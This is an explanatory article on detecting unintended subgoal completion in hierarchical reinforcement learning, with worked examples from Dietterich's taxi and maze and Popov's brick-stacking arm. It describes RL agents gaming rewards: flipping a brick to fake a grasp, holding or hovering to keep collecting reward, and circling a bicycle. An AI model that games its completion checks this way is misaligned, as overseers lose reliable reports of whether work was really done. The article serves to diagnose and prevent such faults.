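# Detecting unintended subgoal completion in hierarchical reinforcement learning agents

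## Subtasks, termination and completion

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns to handle a long task by breaking it into shorter ones. An upper level chooses the next subtask, and a lower level carries it out, stops, and returns control. A delivery robot, for example, might have one learned routine for reaching the stairs and another for going down them. The system needs a signal that a subtask is done, because the upper level uses it to plan or the training procedure gives reward based on it. That signal can be sent even when what the designer wanted has not happened. Part of the difficulty in noticing this is verbal, because "it stopped", "it succeeded" and "it did what we meant" are different conditions, and the standard formalisms distinguish only some of them.

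In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in small time steps. At each step it observes the *state* of the environment, takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total of future reward, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that gives later rewards less weight. An agent without a hierarchy (a "flat" agent) has to make a new decision at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone controller that acts every 0.03 seconds and so makes 1,000 decisions in a 30-second mission. An agent that chooses among subtasks may have to make only a handful of decisions.

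### Options

A subtask is usually formalised as an *option*, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards behind the last paragraph.) The entry condition I is the set of states where the option may start, π is the subtask policy, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. The agent can start the option only if the current state is in I. It then takes an action from π, observes the new state s′, and either stops, with probability β(s′), or takes the next action. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option is available only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option terminates when the door is open.

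The basic way to use options is *call-and-return*, as described in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017). The upper level picks an option available in the current state, and the agent follows that option's policy until the option terminates. The upper level then picks again, and this repeats until the episode ends.

The triple doesn't record whether the option succeeded. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot that docks with its battery charger, using a policy that covers only the states in which the charger is within sight. They set β to 1 when the robot has docked and everywhere outside the entry condition, so the option stops whether the robot is charging or has lost sight of the charger. They also allow options to time out regardless of the state the agent has reached. In another of their examples, a grid of four rooms, a third of all moves go in an unintended direction, and each option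 is meant to bring the agent to a particular hallway. The option stops in every state outside the room, including the wrong hallway. When Sutton and colleagues wanted these options to learn their own policies, they had to go outside the triple and assign each stopping state a value, +1 for the target hallway and 0 for every other state outside the room. A reward like this, which depends on how a subtask ends and is separate from the reward for the whole task, is called a *pseudo-reward*.

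### Named targets and hand-written goals

In the goal-conditioned form of subtask, the upper level names a target and a single lower-level policy takes that target as an extra input. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, defines a goal by its target, a reward function that scores states with respect to that target, and a continuation function that sets the timescale for reaching it. The target is very often a state of the environment. The idea goes back to the feudal reinforcement learning of the early 1990s, in which "managers" set subgoals for "workers" and reward them for getting there. Since the upper level can name almost any state, designers don't write a separate completion condition for each one. They use one general rule for all of them, typically some measure of how close the agent came.

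Termination can be even less closely tied to success than in the charger example. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper level gives the lower level an option based on the current state and the final goal, the lower level acts on it, and every option lasts a fixed number of steps. Because the agent moves to the next subtask when those steps run out, whether or not it has completed the current one, any completion signal must be in the reward that trains the lower level.

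In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) has the designer define each subtask by specifying three things: a termination predicate, which divides the states into those where the subtask is active and those where it is over; the actions or smaller subtasks that the subtask may use; and a pseudo-reward for the states in which it can end. His running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares. The passenger's starting square and destination are each chosen at random from these four. There are 500 states, given by 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (the marked squares or inside the taxi) and four destinations. The taxi has six actions: a step in each compass direction, Pickup and Putdown. The reward is −1 for each action, −10 for an illegal Pickup or Putdown, and 20 for a successful delivery.

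Dietterich divides the taxi task into subtasks. Navigate(t) drives the taxi to marked square t. Get uses Navigate and then Pickup to collect the passenger, Put uses Navigate and then Putdown to deliver them, and Root, the whole task, calls Get and Put. The subtasks call one another like subroutines, with a stack to track which ones are still open. In his example, the taxi starts one square away from the passenger and the ride takes seven moves. Get receives a reward of −2 (for a move and a Pickup), Put receives −8 for its actions and +20 for the delivery, and the total is +10.

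In practice, Dietterich found it simplest to write two conditions for each subtask. The termination predicate determines where the subtask stops, and a goal predicate determines which stopping states count as success. Goal states have a pseudo-reward of 0. All other stopping states have a fixed penalty, −100 for example, large enough that ending in a goal state is always the better choice. The goal predicate is a completion condition, and he warns that it is easy to get wrong, which can cause what he calls "undesired termination" bugs. The pseudo-reward is used only during learning. When the trained taxi runs, the execution procedure removes any terminated subtask from the stack, whether or not it ended in a goal state, and the parent subtask continues.

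### Where it stops, where it counts, where it is really done

The program contains both of Dietterich's conditions, but not the designer's judgment of which results are acceptable. This gives three sets of states to track: T, where a subtask stops; G, where the system counts it as done; and D, where the designer would say it is done. In the taxi scheme, G lies inside T because only a subtask that has stopped can count as complete. D need not match either set. Anyone with the code can look up T and G, but D is mostly unwritten and tends to become clear gradually, as the designer looks at examples and objects to some of them.

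The table below sorts the possible endings for Get, supposing that the designer has added a time limit. The examples are constructed.

| How Get ends | Completion signal? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger is in the taxi | Yes | Intended completion |
| The taxi is on the passenger's square, the passenger is still on the kerb, and a careless completion condition checks only the square | Yes | Unintended completion |
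| Time runs out in a far corner of the grid | No | Plain failure |
| The passenger boards on the last permitted step, and the program checks the clock first | No | A success that the system misses |

As a first definition, an unintended completion is a completion signal for an ending inside G but outside D. The taxi world shows why this definition needs one extension. Since the passenger's square and destination are both random, they should coincide in about one episode in four. Dietterich requires the taxi to pick up and drop off the passenger even then. But his termination predicate for Put is that the passenger is at the destination, which in these episodes is true before the taxi moves. A Root task with the same completion condition would return as finished after zero steps. (This case is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that Dietterich's program behaved this way.) Requiring the taxi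 to be on the square as well would help, except in episodes where the taxi starts there. In those episodes, the state before the ride and the state after it are the same one of the 500, so no condition on states can distinguish a completed ride from one that never happened; only the history differs.

D therefore has to cover how the agent reached its final state as well as the state itself. Sutton and colleagues define the *history* of an option as the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards since it began. If D is a set of acceptable histories, an unintended completion is any run that the system signals as complete but whose history lies outside D. This includes runs that end in the wrong state and runs that reach the right state by an unacceptable route.

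*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a bad route. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, though the box still ends up where it should. A more careful G would have caught the broken vase, which is part of the end state, but the paper points out that there may be many kinds of "vase" and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every one. Other bad routes leave no trace in the end state. A hospital robot that cuts through a ward it should keep out of arrives at the same door, in the same condition, as one that went round (again a constructed case).

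Plain failure is easier to detect. The subtask stops outside G without sending a completion signal, so these failures can be counted from the training log. An unintended completion is logged as a success and raises the success rate. The success rate would therefore rise whether the policy was getting better at the job or had found an easier way into G. This assumes that the completion condition is separate from the termination condition. If the upper level treats every stop as "done", every timeout is an unintended completion, and so is every arrival in the wrong hallway.

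### What reaches the upper level

One might hope that the upper level would notice when a subtask had gone wrong, since it has to live with the consequences. How much it can notice depends on what it receives. In the basic learning method that Sutton and colleagues set out for call-and-return agents, each option is an "indivisible, opaque unit". After option o has run from state s to state s′, the upper level revises its estimate Q(s, o) of how good it is to choose o in s:

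Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α ( r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) )

Here α is the learning rate, k is the number of steps the option took, r is the discounted reward it collected on the way, and the maximum is over the options o′ that could come next. The upper level's update uses only the starting state, the stopping state, r and k, so the route between the two states affects it only through r and k. If the designer has penalised some misbehaviour, as Dietterich did with illegal pickups, the penalty lowers r, but r also includes every other reward collected during the option. Misbehaviour that the designer has not penalised doesn't affect the update unless it changes the duration or the stopping state.

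A wrong termination condition is easier to notice than a bad route, but the failure can appear in a different subtask. Suppose Dietterich's worked case used the careless version of Get from the table, which stops as soon as the taxi reaches the passenger's square. Get now takes one step instead of two, so its own results improve. Put then starts with an empty taxi, drives seven squares, attempts an illegal Putdown and incurs the penalty. The taxi never earns the reward of 20 for delivery. Someone reading the results subtask by subtask would see that Get had improved slightly and Put had stopped working, and would reasonably start by debugging Put.

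An upper level with access to the full state could in principle do better, because the passenger's location is one of the variables. But much of the appeal of a hierarchy is that the upper level can ignore some of the state. Dietterich shows that Root can store its estimates of what follows Get as 16 numbers, one for each pair of source and destination, where a full table would need 500. This saving depends on Get ending in the same way wherever the taxi began. If Get ended properly from one half of the grid and wrongly from the other, each of the 16 numbers would blend the two cases. Feudal systems withhold more from the upper level by design. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains that their managers are not told what choices the workers made to satisfy a command, since the system can learn without that information. Klissarov and colleagues list being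 able to reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for exactly how it was solved as one of the general attractions of hierarchy. An upper level that has this benefit in full probably cannot also be expected to check the solution.

Sutton and colleagues stress, however, that options are policies over ordinary actions, which one can examine and change, and that treating them as sealed units is a limitation of one family of learning methods. They also describe agents that look inside an option while it runs and abandon it when another choice has a higher estimated value. That test compares expected reward, so it would not by itself expose a false completion. But it does show that the step-by-step record is available to anyone, including the person testing the agent, who need not share the upper level's restricted view.

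### Hierarchy as a means of oversight

Some researchers also hope this arrangement will improve safety. Amodei and colleagues discuss hierarchical reinforcement learning as an approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising an agent when it is impractical to evaluate every training example thoroughly. They imagine an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. No user can do thousands of these inspections, so training relies on simpler checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can pass by covering the dirt.

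Hierarchy offers a way to train agents with fewer hard-to-obtain judgements of the whole task. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a top-level agent that takes a small number of abstract actions over long stretches of time and delegates each one to sub-agents, which may delegate in turn. The top-level agent gives its sub-agents "a synthetic reward signal representing correct completion of the action". The sub-agents therefore get frequent feedback even if the reward for the whole task is very sparse, and the top-level agent can learn from that sparse reward because the sub-agents handle the details. The paper concludes that a successful approach to hierarchical reinforcement learning "might naturally facilitate scalable oversight".

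This argument depends on the word "correct". Someone or something still has to judge whether the work is good, but the scheme moves most of that judging from a person, who looks rarely and carefully, to completion conditions that run automatically after every subtask. This can help, because it is much easier to specify whether a passenger is in the taxi than whether a user would be happy with the office, and a designer may well get many small conditions right where one large one would have been too hard. Klissarov and colleagues add that people may find it easier to follow and correct an agent that acts through a sequence of meaningful skills, such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", than one that acts through forces on joints, though they note that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. Even a clear skill name usually describes only what the designer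 intended the subtask to do. In an invented example, a log would still print "reach the stairs" if the policy had learned to stop at the edge of a loading dock, and a supervisor who read only the names would be no more able to notice the error than the upper level.

Amodei and colleagues note in a footnote that subagents in hierarchical reinforcement learning may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as a human may worry that the top-level agent's actions do not serve the human's. They call the analogy intriguing and suggest that there may be fruitful parallels between hierarchical learning and several parts of the safety problem. They judge subagents by the top-level agent's goals, which is a weaker standard than the designer's intended outcome. If the top-level reward covers boxes and time but not vases, a subtask policy that knocks over the vase and delivers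 the box two seconds sooner may serve the top-level agent perfectly well.

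## How a subtask can be completed wrongly

An inspector who suspects a fault in a subtask usually starts with the training log, which records success rates, rewards, durations and perhaps the state in which each run stopped. The table below lists five possible faults. The success rate alone is a poor way to detect them, because only one of them, a subtask that never finishes, reliably lowers it during training.

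| Fault | Cause | Trace in the logs | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong end state counts as success | The completion condition checks too little | High success rate; end states bunch together somewhere odd and easy to reach | Judge a sample of "successful" end states by a measure that the reward does not use |
| The right end state, reached by a harmful route | Neither the reward nor the completion condition covers the route | Often none; sometimes unusually short runs | Score whole histories with a measure kept out of training |
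| An end state that satisfies its own subtask but not the next | The completion condition ignores what the next subtask needs | This subtask succeeds and the next one fails | Start the next subtask from the recorded end states, then from standard ones, and compare |
| The subtask does not finish, because unfinished work pays | Reward for a halfway state continues for as long as the agent stays there | High reward, few completions, many timeouts close to the goal | Add up what waiting and finishing each pay; change the payments and retrain |
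| The policy pursues something that merely coincided with the goal in training | Training never separated the two | None until the surroundings change | Separate the two and see which one the policy follows |

A subtask that never finishes sends no completion signal, so it is not an unintended completion as defined above. The table includes it because it also results from a reward that differs from what the designer wanted.

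### Three failures with two bricks

One robotics experiment showed three of these faults. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasts 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds). The agent has a single flat policy, but its reward includes a separate term for each stage of the task, and these terms can go wrong in the same ways as pseudo-rewards.

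| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.0 |

The arm needed the intermediate rewards. With the stacking reward alone, it made no progress on the full task, because random movements almost never stack a brick. When a reward for grasping was added, it slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching as well made this much faster, but the arm learned nothing beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only when Popov and colleagues added smoothly varying rewards, which rose as the fingers approached the first brick and again, from 0.25 to 0.5, as the grasped brick approached its place on the second.

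Popov and colleagues report three unexpected failures they saw while designing rewards for a robot arm that grasps and stacks a brick. The arm picked up the brick with a grasp unsuitable for stacking. It held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. It also flipped the brick over, because the reward measured the brick's height at the wrong point. The researchers describe each failure briefly and show examples on video, but do not say how often each one happened. Their final policies completed the full task 95.5% of the time over 1,000 random starts.

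### The flipped brick

According to the paper's reward table, a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That depends on which part of the brick is measured. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the faulty version measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick puts that face on top, so the arm collects the grasping reward without grasping the brick.

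The arm received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm. Krakovna made this correction in a comment on their post, which reads as though the reward grew with height. A reader had asked why the arm didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. That would have been harder and earned no more reward. An inspector can use the same reasoning to look for false completions among the easiest states that pass a threshold. If the reward is instead proportional to a measurement, false completions are more likely to lie at the extremes.

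If grasping were a separate subtask judged by the height of the brick's bottom face, every flipped brick would trigger a completion signal, and the measured success rate might well be excellent. Checking the brick's orientation would close this loophole, but others might remain. For the stacking condition, Krakovna and colleagues list two requirements besides the height of the bottom face: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that it is easy to miss one.

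The confirming test therefore needs a second measure that was not used in training, such as contact for a grasp. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) counts a grasp as successful only if both finger pads touch the cube and the cube has risen more than 5 mm. This condition must hold for two consecutive steps and at least three steps after the gripper closes. A flipped brick lying on the table would fail this test. The success of a whole task can also be measured separately. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a model's prediction of progress determines when the robot records a step as complete and when the plan ends, but the evaluation measures task success independently of these decisions.

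### A good ending that leaves the next subtask stuck

The unsuitable grasp is harder to classify because the arm is holding the brick, so someone who inspected only the grasping stage could accept it. The problem appears at the *hand-over*, when one subtask ends and the next starts from the state it left. *ManiSkillFormer* (2026) has a similar case in which a robot pours from a cup by grasping, moving and rotating it. If the robot grasps the cup at edge points and from a vertical direction, rotating it cannot produce a pouring motion. *LodeStar* (2025) describes the general problem as a "hand-off" failure, in which one skill ends in a state that the next cannot handle.

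*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated household robot whose learned skills turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the skills started from clean snapshots taken from demonstrations, the robot picked up the object in 28 of 29 trials and opened the door in all 7. When the same skills ran one after another, each starting where the last had ended, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan over thirty runs of ten tasks. In one example, the robot opened a door as instructed but moved the next object out of view in doing so.

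These figures are only partly evidence against the completion conditions. The samples are small, and the two results were measured differently. A vision-language model with human review judged the single skills, while one person scored the long runs from videos. Rui and colleagues also found that in most hand-overs the robot had failed by running out of steps before it reached a state from which it could continue, not by advancing too early. But some of the problem lay in what counted as "done". When they required the robot to finish its approach within arm's reach of the object, not just in the same region, the logs contained 12 more failures of readiness and 25 more attempts to move closer, and the robot recovered on a task that involved turning on a radio.

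A drop in the next subtask's success rate is a reason to check the hand-over, but it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the earlier subtask or the next policy. *Long-VLA* (2025) shows this decline when subtasks run in sequence and suggests that the cause is a mismatch between the states a policy encounters and those it was trained on. In that case, the earlier subtask may have been completed as the designer intended, and the next policy handles too narrow a range of states. One way to find out is to restore the recorded end state and let a person or a hand-written controller continue from it. If they can do so easily, the next policy needs more training. If they can't, for example because the arm is holding a brick in a way that makes it impossible to use, the completion condition for grasping is too loose.

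### Why an agent might avoid finishing

The arm that held its brick and did not stack it was responding to the order of the rewards. Popov and colleagues report total rewards of over 100 for episodes of 150 steps. A single reward of 1.0 could not produce that total, so the arm must have been rewarded at every step in which a condition held. They do not give the exact sequence of rewards in the failed version, so the following schedule is hypothetical.

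Suppose the arm is holding the brick and 100 steps remain. Lowering the brick, aligning it and letting go takes 10 steps, during which neither the grasp condition nor the stack condition holds. After that, the stacked bricks earn 1.0 per step. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt earns nothing more. Ignoring the discount:

- holding the brick to the end pays 100 × 0.25 = 25;
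- trying to stack it pays p × 90 × 1.0 = 90p on average.

Stacking is the better choice only when its probability of success, p, is above 25/90, or about 0.28. An expert arm should clearly stack. A beginner that succeeds one time in ten expects 9 from trying and 25 from doing nothing, and if it stops trying, it gets no better at stacking. The reward has the right optimum, but the learner may never reach it. It helps to start some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, as Popov and colleagues did, because this gives the arm more practice at the last stage. Results improved for every reward they tried this with except the stacking reward alone.

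The same rewards cause a worse problem in a hierarchy. A subtask normally stops when it succeeds, so reaching "bricks stacked" would earn 1.0 once and end the reward from holding. Holding would then earn 25 and stacking at most 1, even if the arm never fails. More practice would not help, because holding would be the optimal policy. A completion bonus above 25 would make stacking the better choice, and so would Dietterich's penalty of −100 for stopping outside the goal, provided it also applied to timeouts. However, a large bonus would also increase the reward for exploiting any loophole in the completion condition.

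Nouri and colleagues met a real case of this while training a robot to lift a cube. An early version of their reward paid for the cube's height at each step, and the robot hovered at an intermediate height, collecting reward without completing the task. They changed the reward to pay only for new progress:

Δ(z) = max(0, z − z_max)

where z is the cube's current height and z_max the greatest height so far in the episode. The multiplier on this term is 500, so with heights in metres a lift of 10 cm earns 50 in total, however long it takes. Hovering earns nothing, and completion earns a further 5. In the logs, the old fault would have looked like a rising reward with no matching rise in completions, which is why an inspector should plot the two separately.

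### Routes and coincidences

A harmful route, like the one that breaks the vase, is the hardest of these faults to find in an ordinary log. An unusually short duration may be a sign of one. The hospital robot that cuts through the forbidden ward arrives early, so the fastest completions are worth replaying first. But some harmful routes take as long as harmless ones.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a suite of small environments for testing safety properties, including the avoidance of side effects. Each environment has a performance function that is hidden from the agent. The agent learns from its reward, and the researchers judge it by the hidden score. An inspector can do the same for a subtask by scoring the recorded history for collisions, forbidden areas or damage. The score can take a lot of time and computation, because it is needed only for a sample of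 runs. It will still miss any harm that its author did not think of, and if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the hidden score looks good, the score stops being an independent check.

Leike and colleagues also use the two scores to sort problems. A problem is one of specification if the reward and the performance function differ, and one of robustness if they agree but the agent still behaves badly. Goal misgeneralization, in which a policy pursues something that merely coincided with the goal, can arise even when the reward is correct. Suppose a green lamp hung over the loading door throughout training. A policy that heads for the door and one that heads for the lamp would produce identical logs, but if someone then moved the lamp, the second policy would go to the wrong place. A completion condition based on the robot's position would record a failure, while one that used a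 camera to look for the lamp would record a success. Rewriting the reward would not help, because it was already correct; the training needs episodes in which the door and the lamp are apart.

### Potential-based shaping

Extra reward for progress towards a goal, called *reward shaping*, can give an agent a reason to loiter, though there is a well-known way to avoid this. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses an agent learning to ride a bicycle to explain the problem. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move earns −1, a move in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One move forward and one move back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough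 can earn more than one that reaches the goal.

The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted difference:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with every move towards the goal, then a move forward and a move back earn a total of (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as before shaping.

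The same cancellation happens along any path. Over T steps, the extra payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the two ends, so the sum is said to *telescope*. The starting potential Φ(s₀) does not depend on what the agent does. If the final term is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

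The final term needs care in a hierarchy because subtasks end often. In a task that never ends, the term goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. For tasks that do end, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual safeguard is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, with a similar condition for time limits. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that otherwise the final term depends on where the episode stopped and can change the optimal policy. A subtask trained on its own reward therefore needs zero potential wherever it may stop, including at a timeout.

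In the constructed brick schedule, with no discount, the grasp reward could be replaced by a potential of 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and 0 in all other states, including every stopping state. The arm then receives 0.25 when it picks up the brick and nothing for continuing to hold it. It loses that 0.25 whether it stacks the brick or waits until time runs out, but stacking also earns 1.0. Its total is therefore 1.0 for stacking and 0 for waiting, no matter how long it could have held the brick.

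Potential-based shaping does not correct a wrong reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping preserves the order of the returns of all policies. If the reward ranks policies wrongly, they stay wrongly ranked after shaping. Suppose a grasping subtask gives a reward of 1.0 when the brick's bottom face is above 3 cm, and flipping the brick achieves this sooner or more reliably than picking it up. Adding a potential changes both returns by the same constant, so flipping remains the better policy, and the potential may even help the arm discover it faster. In simple tabular Q-learning, as Bahrpeyma explains, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its first estimate of how good each state is. Further experience then moves that estimate towards the values implied by the reward.

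Whether shaping would have prevented the flipped brick thus depends on the role of the grasp reward. In Popov and colleagues' flat agent, this reward was an aid to learning, and the real objective was to stack two bricks. If the reward had been written as a potential, the arm would have had no lasting gain from flipping the brick, even if the potential had been measured at the wrong point. But if a designer makes grasping a separate subtask with its own completion condition, that condition becomes the objective, and the designer has to correct the mistake in the condition itself.

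## Writing the conditions for stopping and for success

A completion condition is easier to write and correct when it is separate from the rule for stopping. Dietterich separates them with two predicates. T(s) means that the subtask stops in state s, and G(s) means that stopping there counts as success. The fixed penalty for stopping outside G, −100 in his example, has to be larger than the total penalty for moves along the longest route the subtask could legitimately need. If each move carries a penalty of 1 and the goal is 120 moves away, a policy that can stop somewhere else at once loses about 100 by doing so and 120 by reaching the goal.

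### Two doors

Dietterich uses a small maze to show that a correct G can still produce poor behaviour. A robot starts somewhere in the left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. It can move north, south or east, and each move earns −1. An upper door and a lower door connect the rooms. The subtask Exit ends when the robot has left the left-hand room, and the subtask GotoGoal ends at the goal. Leaving by either door counts as success for Exit, so both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0 and the best policy for Exit is to take the nearer one. But the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower, so taking the nearer door can make the whole route longer.

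The table works this out for a constructed cell that is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper.

| Door | Moves to the door | Exit's total, both doors at 0 | Moves from door to goal | Exit's total, doors at −2 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | −2 | 6 | −2 − 6 = −8 |
| Upper | 4 | −4 | 2 | −4 − 2 = −6 |

If the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors, Exit takes the lower door and the robot makes eight moves in all. If the pseudo-reward at each door equals the total reward for the rest of the journey, Exit takes the upper door and the robot makes six. The upper door is better from any cell where it is less than four moves farther away than the lower one.

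The two policies illustrate two standards. In a *recursively optimal* policy, every subtask maximizes its own reward, including the pseudo-reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Taking the nearer door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may fall short of the best possible policy, because the hierarchy can exclude the best one, for example by forbidding an action within a subtask.

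Dietterich's learning algorithm is designed to reach only recursive optimality. It can therefore solve each subtask without considering the context in which the agent will use it, so several parents can share one solution and each solution can depend on less of the state. But the designer has to supply the value of each way a subtask can end, and finding −2 and −6 requires solving the right-hand room first. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but is not always faster than solving the whole problem without a hierarchy. Dietterich himself suggests defining a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards and letting the learner choose among them.

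If the designer accepts either door, a robot that leaves by the lower one has not produced an unintended completion. The completion signal is correct, and the fault lies in how the two acceptable endings are valued relative to each other. If the designer would reject the lower door on inspection, for instance because the next subtask cannot start from there, that door should not be in the goal set G.

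### A robot that keeps changing rooms

Dietterich's example of an "undesired termination" bug comes from the same maze. Suppose the robot can now also move west. The designer models the conditions for GotoGoal on those for Exit, so that the subtask stops, and succeeds, if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A robot that has just come through the lower door can go back out in one move, for a reward of −1, or reach the goal in six, for −6, so the best policy for GotoGoal is to go back. The upper level then calls Exit, which brings the robot through the door again, and the two subtasks alternate forever. According to Dietterich, this happens from all but a few states near the goal.

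The repair changes one line:

- before: G(s) = the robot is at the goal, or outside the right-hand room
- after: G(s) = the robot is at the goal

T stays the same. GotoGoal still stops if the robot leaves the room, but leaving now earns −1 − 100 = −101, compared with −6 for reaching the goal. A designer who had used one predicate for both stopping and success would have had no separate definition of success to change.

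In a log, this bug would appear as two subtasks that succeed every time and a main task that never ends. An inspector can find it by counting completed subtasks per completed task, or by looking for a repeating sequence of completions that returns the agent to where it was. The faulty conditions would have caused no trouble in the original maze, because the robot could not move west and so could not go back through a door. Adding an action to an agent is therefore a reason to review conditions that used to work.

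### When time runs out

A time limit belongs in T but not in G. In many goal-conditioned agents, the upper level chooses a new subgoal when the lower level either gets close enough to the old one or uses up its budget of actions (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*). Control returns to the upper level the same way in both cases, so the program has to record which one occurred.

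That record can be lost later, when the training procedure stores the run for reuse. In *hindsight action relabelling*, the procedure replaces the subgoal that the upper level chose with the state that the lower level reached. Gürtler and colleagues describe this as "pretending" that the lower level can already reach whatever it is assigned. The lower level changes as it learns, so the same subgoal leads to different results at different times. Relabelling is useful because it hides much of this change from the upper level. But a robot that ran out of time halfway to the stairs appears in the stored data as one that was sent to the halfway point and arrived.

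A success rate computed from relabelled data would be close to perfect whatever the policy did, so the original subgoal and the original verdict should be logged separately. Some methods also leave a share of runs unrelabelled, called *testing transitions*, and penalise the upper level when the lower level misses the subgoal in them. Without this penalty, the upper level would not learn to avoid subgoals that are out of reach. Testing transitions are a better source for a success rate than relabelled data.

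### Distance thresholds

For subgoals that the upper level names, the completion condition is usually a distance rule:

G(s) is true if the distance between f(s) and g is less than ε

Here g is the subgoal, ε is a threshold, and f extracts the relevant coordinates from the state, such as the robot's position. The designer chooses both ε and f, and the two choices cause different errors.

Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues tested the first choice in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if ε is too small, the lower level may never reach a subgoal and so has nothing to learn from, and that if ε is too large, the lower level learns to reach subgoals imprecisely, which hinders the main task. They took the thresholds that the creators of two methods, HAC and HiTS, had tuned and multiplied them by factors from 0.25 to 4. HAC gives every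 subgoal the same amount of time, while HiTS, by Gürtler and colleagues, sets a time for each one. In the four tasks, the agent steers a ship through an opening drawbridge, swings a pendulum upright, climbs using two moving platforms, or moves a robot arm to a given position. The table shows the average success rate near the end of training, in percent.

| Task | Method | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |
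|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge | HAC | 97.5 | 60.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Drawbridge | HiTS | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Pendulum | HAC | 47.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 77.1 | 64.9 |
| Pendulum | HiTS | 81.2 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 70.8 |
| Platforms | HAC | 37.0 | 27.6 | 43.5 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Platforms | HiTS | 66.8 | 75.8 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 14.3 |
| Robot arm | HAC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 90.1 |
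| Robot arm | HiTS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 |

Loosening the threshold fourfold lowered success in seven of the eight rows, even though a looser threshold accepts every ending that a tighter one does. Tightening it also lowered success in some cases, such as HAC on the pendulum. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, which often differed widely (the standard deviation for HiTS on the platforms at the original threshold is 35 points). The small differences therefore mean little, but the large ones show that a threshold cannot be reused on another task or method without testing.

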